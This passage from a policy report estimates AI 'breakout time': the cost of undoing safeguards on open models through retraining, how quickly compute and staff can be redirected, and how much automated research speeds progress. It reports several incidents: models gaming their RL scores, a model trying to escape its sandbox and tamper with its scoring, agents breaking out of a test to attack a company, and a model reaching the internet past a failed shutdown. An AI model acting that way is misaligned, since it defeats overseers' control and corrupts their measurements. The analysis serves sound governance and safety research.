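By that formula, the original training took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP and the full attack about 1.3 × 10^19, or 0.06% as much. On a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, the training would take 22 months and the attack nine hours. So the most durable safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tested is known to withstand about nine chip-hours of attack. It might withstand much more, since the test ended before the safeguard failed. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the amount is small in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at very little extra cost.

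They think good data may be a bigger obstacle. The research material they used is a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, yet it and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and find experts willing to help. If so, the data would cost hundreds of times more than the computing, and gathering it would presumably take weeks or months, while the training takes a day. It is unclear how good the data would have to be.

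An attacker can also give the model the missing information as text, without retraining it. The filtered models could make good use of hazardous passages supplied this way. O'Brien and colleagues blocked this by adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's handling of hazardous text. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with texts. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model adds less in that case.

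The experiment measured factual knowledge, and producing a weapon takes much more than that. Even knowledge was hard to measure, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built cleaner versions of the questions.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that a milder filter may achieve little. The company roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the model's training datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this filter. A model can probably learn a fact from half as many examples. Wallace and colleagues also draw a more reassuring inference, that attackers may gain little by putting the missing biology back.

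### Biological design models

Protein language models learn from protein sequences as ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. They are small, and developers usually release them openly. The main safeguard for several of them has been to leave viral sequences out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured how long that safeguard lasts.

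Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and left their other predictions largely intact. The loss in performance grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster as they got bigger. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the excluded sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones.

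| Model | Original training (FLOP, by the formula) | Further training (FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 150 million parameters | 2.8 × 10^20 | 2.9–4.4 × 10^17 | 0.10–0.16% |
| Protein model, 650 million | 1.2 × 10^21 | 4.1–4.6 × 10^18 | 0.33–0.37% |
| Protein model, 3 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 1.4–2.4 × 10^19 | 0.25–0.42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' language model, 6.9 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^19 (still resisting) | 0.06% |

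The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours of H100 time, which Maiwald and colleagues price at $47 to $79. They also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That estimate assumes the 305 million tokens are enough to restore the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues reported continued resistance at that point, so $100 is better treated as a minimum.

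Computing costs alone seem unlikely to become a substantial obstacle to recovery in much larger models, although Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become one because it rises with size. Between their two largest models, size grew 4.6-fold and the cost of recovery grew three- to sixfold. If that pattern held for a model a hundred times larger than the bigger of the two, recovery would cost between $1,000 and $17,000. This is a crude extrapolation from two data points, and the true figure could lie well outside the range, but it would have to be higher by a very large factor to deter a company or a state.

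Scarce data offers less protection here than it may for language models. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding and preparing it out of their calculations. Further training on data that the filter had allowed also recovered part of the lost ability to predict mutations. An actor could therefore shorten its breakout time while staying within the rules of an agreement that permits some biological work.

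The study covers only one step of breakout time, restoring a model's predictive ability. Maiwald and colleagues say that they measured capability, not harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model. Someone with a better prediction about a viral protein would still have to decide what to make, make it and test it. The researchers also trained each model only once and studied a single model family, which does relatively poorly on viral proteins even without a filter.

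There is little comparable evidence on other biological models. Maiwald and colleagues mention an experiment on Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, in which retraining on the viruses excluded from its original training data improved some of its worrying abilities. Nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the lost ability was restored.

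### Could a determined actor do better than the testers?

A failed attack shows only that particular attackers failed with particular methods. O'Brien and colleagues concede that tests like theirs give a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. Wallace and colleagues list several possible weaknesses in their own attempt. Their training data was fairly small and covered some skills badly. Their tools were simple, and other researchers have got better results by having a model delegate parts of a task to assistants. They also did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. A state programme with a year to work might address all of these weaknesses.

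However, the testers tried harder than most real attackers could. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's strongest in-house training methods. When the cyber training gave disappointing results, they tried other ways of raising the score, but none added more than four percentage points. gpt-oss had already been through extensive general training, so there may not have been much left to gain. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks for more steps than any of the earlier studies they compared.

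This is a good reply if the attacker is a small group, since a criminal gang is unlikely to train models better than OpenAI does. It is weaker if the attacker is a government, which might use classified data and specialists who would never work for a testing team. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in finding its model safe to release, although SecureBio's part in the biology tests offsets that a little.

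The studies probably underestimate how long a real actor would take. The attacker in them starts with staff, data and working systems, and the tests end before any laboratory work, where the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly failed with or without AI. A real actor might get further than the testers did but take much longer than the hours of computing. None of the teams timed the whole job from the decision to a tested capability, so any figure would be a guess. For an actor that already has the weights, the experts and the data, a few weeks seems plausible. Without the experts or the data, it could take many months, or the attempt could fail.

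A risk assessment of an open model also goes out of date, because nobody can recall the copies and attackers can later apply better training methods and tools to the same weights. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of August 2025, so a breakout estimate for someone who has that model today would first require repeating the tests with current methods.

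## How quickly can chips and researchers be reassigned?

If adapting an existing model is not enough to reach the end point, an actor has to train a stronger one. The final training run may be the quickest part. The largest developers have a million H100-equivalents, which can complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Preparing data, testing methods and training the model further afterwards would probably stretch the effort to several months. Nobody seems to have timed such a switch from start to finish. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training and moved staff to other work.

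### The length of the run

The time a run takes is:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips lose some time waiting for data and for one another. For 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

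A million chips would finish in about 15 days if utilisation stayed at 40%. Utilisation might well fall, because the chips in a large run have to combine their results after every step, which gets harder as more chips are added.

Even at smaller scale, 40% is somewhat generous. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35% for the main runs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed both companies use H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and slower links between chips. At those rates, the run above would take 100,000 chips 165 to 386 days.

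Reinforcement learning (RL), which usually follows the main run, uses chips even less efficiently because most of the work is inference, in which the model produces attempts for scoring. Denain and Wu put RL utilisation at 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, an RL stage with a tenth of the main run's FLOP would take 58 days on 100,000 chips. Adding chips may also help less than in the main run. If an attempt takes 29 hours, as Astra's attack on the browser did, the first score arrives after 29 hours however many chips the developer has.

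### Freeing the chips

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates how many chips five leading developers were using in December 2025. The run times below come from applying the formula to those estimates, again for 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% interval) | Days on a tenth of them | Days on half | Days on all |
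|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | 83 | 17 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | 91 | 18 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 122 | 24 | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | 145 | 29 | 15 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | 235 | 47 | 24 |

The last two columns are too optimistic because they treat chips of several kinds at many sites as one cluster. But the chip counts are also a year old, and OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

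OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference for customers, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research that year, with the research cost spread over several years.

OpenAI could probably have done the run in under three weeks without taking any chips from its customers. Cutting off all its customers would have saved about eight days, but OpenAI would have lost most of its income and attracted a great deal of attention. The customers' chips matter more if the end point needs a much larger run. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take 166 days on half of OpenAI's chips and 83 days on all of them.

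Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out that developers also have more spare compute relative to the size of a training run, because they kept building data centres while the growth of their training runs slowed.

A developer may still need the consent of whoever owns the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and SpaceX now rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google. Chips can therefore change users without moving, but an owner that objected to a project could refuse to extend the lease or perhaps end it. A government in a hurry could order the owner to hand the chips over, which might be faster than negotiating with the developer.

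### Using inference chips for training

Training and inference use much the same arithmetic, but processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The paper cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Chips doing that much inference could in principle train a model of the same size on 12 trillion tokens in a year. Developers at the time were training models on about 10 trillion tokens, so the inference chips could have done a full training run in about ten months. These figures are several model generations old, but the threefold ratio should still be roughly right.

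The real conversion rate could be better or worse than this. Chips achieve lower utilisation in inference than in training, so the same chips might do more arithmetic after switching to training. But a large training run has to link tens of thousands of chips, while a copy of a model needs only a small group to serve customers. An operator that bought chips only for inference may have connected them with a cheaper, slower network, and would then have to install a faster one or accept a slower training run.

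A developer whose inference chips are too loosely connected for a large training run could often swap work between clusters. RL rollouts, synthetic data generation and many small experiments run well on loosely connected chips, so the developer could move them to its inference chips and keep the well-connected clusters for the main run. The gain depends on how its clusters are wired, which developers don't generally publish. Epoch AI's argument that developers should spend similar amounts on training and inference assumes that they can shift compute freely between the two, so it isn't evidence that they can.

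### Building new capacity

An actor with too few chips has to buy more and find somewhere to run them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports, from Epoch AI's data, that the fastest frontier data centre completed so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site should take 12.

OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a gigawatt corresponds to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. The gigawatt site would take a year to build and could then finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 16 days. For an actor that starts without a data centre, construction is therefore the longest step, and most other preparation can happen during it.

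Finke uses these figures to recommend that states give four months' notice before leaving a treaty limiting AI. The reason is that a rival outside the treaty might have just acquired enough chips and started to build. Four months matches the fastest completed building rather than the slower gigawatt plan, and the rival would still have to train its model after that, which leaves some margin. Finke warns that the margin would shrink if a smaller site, which could be built faster, were enough for a training run at the treaty's limit.

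### Data and staff

A leading developer already has the text for a main training run, but RL needs environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring of the model's attempts. A project aiming at a new capability would have to write many of them, and writing good ones is slow.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that were broken or that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic had plenty of chips during that month, so it was limited by how much time people had to examine each doubtful task.

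A hurried project could skip the checks, but it might end up with a model that cheats. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox (the isolated system meant to contain it) and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. A project with a model like that would struggle to know whether it had reached its end point, since the model might have gamed the test.

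Anthropic also provides the best evidence on reassigning staff. In early April it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while researchers rotated out of pretraining (the main run) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its former work, and most had done so by early summer.

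A company's managers can thus redeploy a large group quickly when they consider it urgent. Anthropic has not published how long the engineers needed to become useful, and security and reliability work is probably closer to an ordinary engineer's experience than designing a training run is. But the researchers who left pretraining and RL already know that work, so a company that wanted to resume it could recall them and spend little time retraining them.

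### Small-scale experiments

Developers test ideas on small models before they commit a large cluster for months. These experiments, along with generating artificial data and training models that are never released, use far more compute than the final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They derive figures of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai from the companies' stock-market filings, covering roughly the following year. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose cost they had to guess, and would be about 12% without it.

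If a breakout project needed the same proportion of experiments as OpenAI, its chips would spend more than nine days on other R&D for every day on the final run. Preparing for a 145-day run would then take over three and a half years on 100,000 chips, or about four and a half months on a million. These estimates are almost certainly too high, because OpenAI's R&D budget also paid for basic research and for products that a project with a single aim could ignore.

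How much of this work a project could skip depends mainly on whether a known method will reach the end point. A developer that only needs a larger version of its last model has already done most of the experiments. One that needs a new method may fail many times before it can begin, and no number of chips guarantees success.

Followers might be able to skip experiments too. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from others what works, or train on the output of their models, and so use a larger share of its compute for final runs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training, and MiniMax does have the highest share of the three companies. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to show whether followers generally use a larger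 share.

### Adding up the stages

Most of the preparation can happen in parallel. Experiments need only a small part of the chips, so they can begin on the first day, while managers are still clearing the large clusters and staff are collecting data. The main training run can't start until all three are finished, because changing the model's design halfway through usually means starting again. RL can't start until the main run has produced a model, but staff can write the environments in the meantime and rehearse on an older model.

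The table shows how this affects the total. It assumes 90 days of preparation, which is a guess for a developer that mostly reuses known methods. It also assumes that the RL stage uses a tenth of the main run's FLOP at 10% utilisation.

| Stage | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation (assumed) | 90 days | 90 days |
| Main run | 145 days | 15 days |
| RL | 58 days | 6 days |
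| Total | 293 days | 111 days |

Using ten times as many chips makes the main run ten times shorter but the whole programme only 2.6 times shorter. The main run takes most of the time with 100,000 chips, but preparation takes most of it with a million, at which point a project would gain more from better staff or a proven method than from another half a million chips. AI systems that do research might shorten the preparation. The totals exclude failed runs and the testing needed to find out whether the project had succeeded.

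An actor that already has a strong enough base model can skip the main training run and go straight to RL. This would save almost five months on 100,000 chips and reduce the compute needed to nearly as little as adapting an existing model takes.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers can stop a training run without wasting the work already done, because they regularly save the model's state as a checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to game its scores during reinforcement learning. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the problem, discarding three days of training, then changed the environments and resumed the run.

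OpenAI's first long interruption followed the July incident in which its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued.

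Restarting everything took more than two weeks. On 18 August a significant number of research projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted its large frontier RL run on 28 August and was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. It is unclear how far the large run had got before the halt. OpenAI called it "planned" in its August statement, which suggests that it had not begun, but described it as restarted in the September one. A delayed start would be weaker evidence about how quickly a developer can resume interrupted work.

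In September OpenAI stopped again after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert. RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

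The company spent those 11 days on security. It had teams of AI agents attack its own systems, repaired the flaws they found and cut off internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Loading the models back onto the chips took at most 11 days and may have taken only a few hours. A developer that keeps its team and clusters intact can therefore probably resume RL within days.

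Anthropic has since delayed a main run, the pretraining of its next model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the run would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay was still in force in early December, so there is no restart to study yet.

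Anthropic is also moving people during this delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarises Amodei's essay as saying that dozens of engineers have left capability work for safety and security teams, and that more than 100 other employees are on the way. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time. This is consistent with preparation taking up much of a programme, since a six-week delay to the main run sets the programme back by less than six weeks if the experiments for that run continue.

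None of these episodes tested breakout. OpenAI resumed work it already knew how to do, with the same staff, models and environments, and it did not have to reach a new capability by a deadline. Its pauses also ended only when the company was satisfied with its security, a condition a breakout project might ignore. Anthropic moved people away from capability research, whereas a breakout project would have to move people into it and get useful work from them.

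Safety requirements also slow developers down between pauses, so their normal pace may overstate how long a reckless project would need. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage, and says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its requirements slow releases. It estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. A project that dropped the monitoring could run up to a fifth more inference on the same chips. Skipping the reviews might save more time than that, but OpenAI has not published how long they take.

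## Does automated AI research shorten breakout time?

Automated research probably shortens breakout time already, but not by much for an actor with few chips. It matters most when preparation takes longer than training. In the illustrative programme on a million H100-equivalents, preparation takes 90 of the 111 days, and much of it is coding and small experiments that AI models now help with.

Some advocates of a pause make a stronger claim, that progress speeds up as it nears a dangerous capability. Their argument goes:

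- Models do a growing share of AI research.
- This makes research faster, so better models arrive sooner.
- Better models do still more of the research, so the last stretch before a dangerous capability takes less time than the one before it.
- A rule that lets developers advance slightly further can therefore cost a lot of warning time.

On this view, going from 80% to 100% of the way to the end point would be quicker than going from 60% to 80%. Suppose the earlier stretch takes 12 months and the later one takes six. A limit at 60% then gives other countries 18 months' warning, and a limit at 80% gives them six. If they need nine months to respond, the higher limit is unsafe, even though a model at 80% can't do anything dangerous itself. Some advocates conclude that developers should delete their strongest existing models.

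Acceleration accounts for only part of the lost warning. Even if both stretches took 12 months, raising the limit would cut the warning from 24 months to 12 because developers would start closer. The percentages are only a convenience, since nobody has a scale for measuring how far along a model is.

### How much of the research do models do?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published an "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, describes how the company built it. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate copy of Claude graded the result.

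Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Epoch AI scale used for these grades. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the model "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

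Anthropic supplied the records, the method and the grader, so outsiders can't check the result. A lenient grader could inflate the 26% figure, but it would have to grade February's work quite differently from August's to produce the whole rise. The rise is therefore better evidence than the figure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence of this kind depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

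Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and the effect on speed depends on what remains. Suppose Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. (Claude's tasks do take time, and it also helps with other work, so 1.35 is only a guide to the size of the effect.)

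This arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, is the best support for the non-linear argument. Automation could rise steadily for years with modest results, and then automating the last few tasks could produce most of the gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the early part of this pattern. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck.

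### The tasks that remain

IFP, a Washington think tank, divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. Models have improved at both, but the evidence for improvement in taste is weaker.

Models now score close to the maximum on software tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced published research about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had reached its ceiling fifteen months later. These models had the original data and code, though, so they didn't have to come up with the research themselves.

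To measure research taste, Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about research with those of its staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. IFP describes another Anthropic experiment, on an open problem in AI safety, in which models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, each with five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, and the problem had a score to improve, which makes it easier for a model than deciding which problem matters. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who had models attempt four research projects autonomously and found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

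Automation should help most when an actor already knows what to build, because the work then requires less research taste. Today's models could do most of the work of repeating a company's last training run on a larger scale, but not most of the work of finding a new method.

### Has progress become faster?

According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times from AI. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not necessarily mean better research.

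There is good reason to distrust such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. A 2025 METR trial found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. But METR also criticises Anthropic's argument in that report for missing the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

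Measurements of the models show less change. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was below the company's threshold for automated research. One test for that threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, but that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had started a steeper trend.

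These results are compatible with AI making researchers faster. As the easy improvements run out, a company may need more research effort just to maintain its usual pace, and AI may be supplying that effort. Also, most of the rise in Anthropic's index came between February and August, too late to have much effect on models already on sale in August. Its effects could appear in models released in late 2026 and 2027.

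### Will the last stretch be shorter?

Each improvement takes less time to find than the last only if the better model speeds up research by more than the next improvement has become harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues express this as a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. With chips and human staff held constant, progress keeps accelerating if:

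return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given capability needs) and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

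The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, it rose by about 9% per point (ln(4) ÷ 16). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, although it is getting stronger.

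Their formula also shows what happens to successive stretches when chips and staff stay fixed. The table assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery.

| Research effort gained per ECI point | Time for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, relative to the previous doubling |
|---|---|
| None | 2 times as long |
| 9% | about 1.3 times as long |
| 15% | about the same |
| 20% | about 0.8 times as long |

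At 9%, automation speeds up every stretch, but each still takes about a third longer than the one before. An actor with fixed resources would therefore slow down as it approached the end point, the opposite of what the pause advocates predict. Ordinary developers avoid this slowdown by adding chips and staff every year, but a hidden project probably couldn't add many and would have no sales to pay for them.

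The 9% figure is too uncertain to show whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already sustains itself. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the top of METR's survey range, each point is worth about 4% and the loop falls well short of either threshold. The calculation also combines the productivity reported for Mythos Preview with the benchmark score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

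The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests the company found the newest models far more useful than their predecessors, though the initial share may have been tiny.

### Delays and partial speed-ups

A breakout might also end before the feedback loop has completed many cycles. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. In the illustrative programme on 100,000 chips, the main training run and the reinforcement learning after it take 203 of the 293 days, and the better research model they produce is ready only when the project is over. On a million chips, the same training takes three weeks, so a project could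 in principle train several generations of assistants. Some improvements, such as better tools or more efficient inference, speed up research sooner because they don't require a new model.

Speed-ups may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run efficiently. But research can at most double the speed of a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential. Once those gains run out, progress would depend on work that AI helps less with. A brief speed-up could still be enough for an actor that was already close to developing a dangerous capability.

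The effect of automated research also depends on which dangerous capability is the goal. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which feed back into AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate. Exploiting software flaws resembles the narrow kind because a program can check whether an attack worked, whereas checking a pathogen design requires a laboratory experiment. Automated research should therefore shorten breakout time more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

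### Experiments need chips too

If a laboratory had ten times as many researchers but no more chips, many of them would be waiting to run experiments. How far the extra researchers could make up for the shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, they are substitutes, so more researchers can keep increasing output by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually stops further gains; at zero, extra researchers add nothing without more chips.

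The effect is large. The table shows total research effort in a laboratory whose labour grows while its compute stays fixed. The figures use the standard formula, with labour and compute given equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
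| 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests they could replace one with the other. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

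They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, so each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham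 and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI (2025) that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which makes the one-third figure look doubtful too. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could bias both if the true ratio changed over the years.

Later work has not resolved the conflict. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human researchers as AI gets cheaper to run and fewer tasks need a human. By design, it leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those shortages would stop an acceleration.

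Whitfill and Wu show that if labour and compute are complements, explosive progress without more chips requires each discovery to make the next one easier, even with constant research effort. They find this fairly implausible. But a useful speed-up is still possible. In the row for 0.5, the laboratory gets 1.8 times as much research effort, which could take weeks off a breakout.

### What automation does for an actor with few chips

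If automated research kept finding methods that needed less compute, a small hidden cluster might eventually be enough for a breakout. That would strengthen Barnett and Scher's warning that governments may have to monitor ever smaller clusters.

Past improvements in pretraining methods have favoured large projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over three years, these rates compound to about 3.4-fold at small scale and 16-fold at the frontier. If automated research produced more methods of the same kind, an actor with few chips would gain much less from them than a leading company would.

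This may be partly because developers expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best on small clusters. A hidden project would have a strong reason to look for them, and could use AI to run many small experiments. Nobody has shown how many such methods exist.

### How much should an estimate allow for automation?

Suppose the 90 days of preparation in the illustrative programme are the time needed without AI. Applying the gains from METR's survey to all of that work gives:

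| Speed of preparation | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 293 days | 111 days |
| 1.4 times as fast | 267 days | 85 days |
| Twice as fast | 248 days | 66 days |

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore that automated research shortens breakout time by about 10 to 15% for an actor with 100,000 chips, and by 25 to 40% for one with a million. Even with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the smaller project would still need about 225 days, because training would take as long as before.

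These allowances are probably too large for preparation, because some of that work involves waiting for experiments or checking tasks by hand. They could be much too small if the project found a better training method. Halving the FLOP needed would save the 100,000-chip project about 100 days, which is longer than all its preparation takes. An estimate should state separately whether it assumes such a discovery. If it starts from a time observed in a leading company in 2026, it should not subtract anything further, because that company's researchers were already using AI.

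The evidence does not yet justify assuming that the last stretch of a breakout will be shorter than the one before it. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and better methods, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, gave 8%. These forecasts came before the rise in Anthropic's index, so they may now be too low. Even an 8% chance would give a government designing a pause reason to keep some warning time in reserve.

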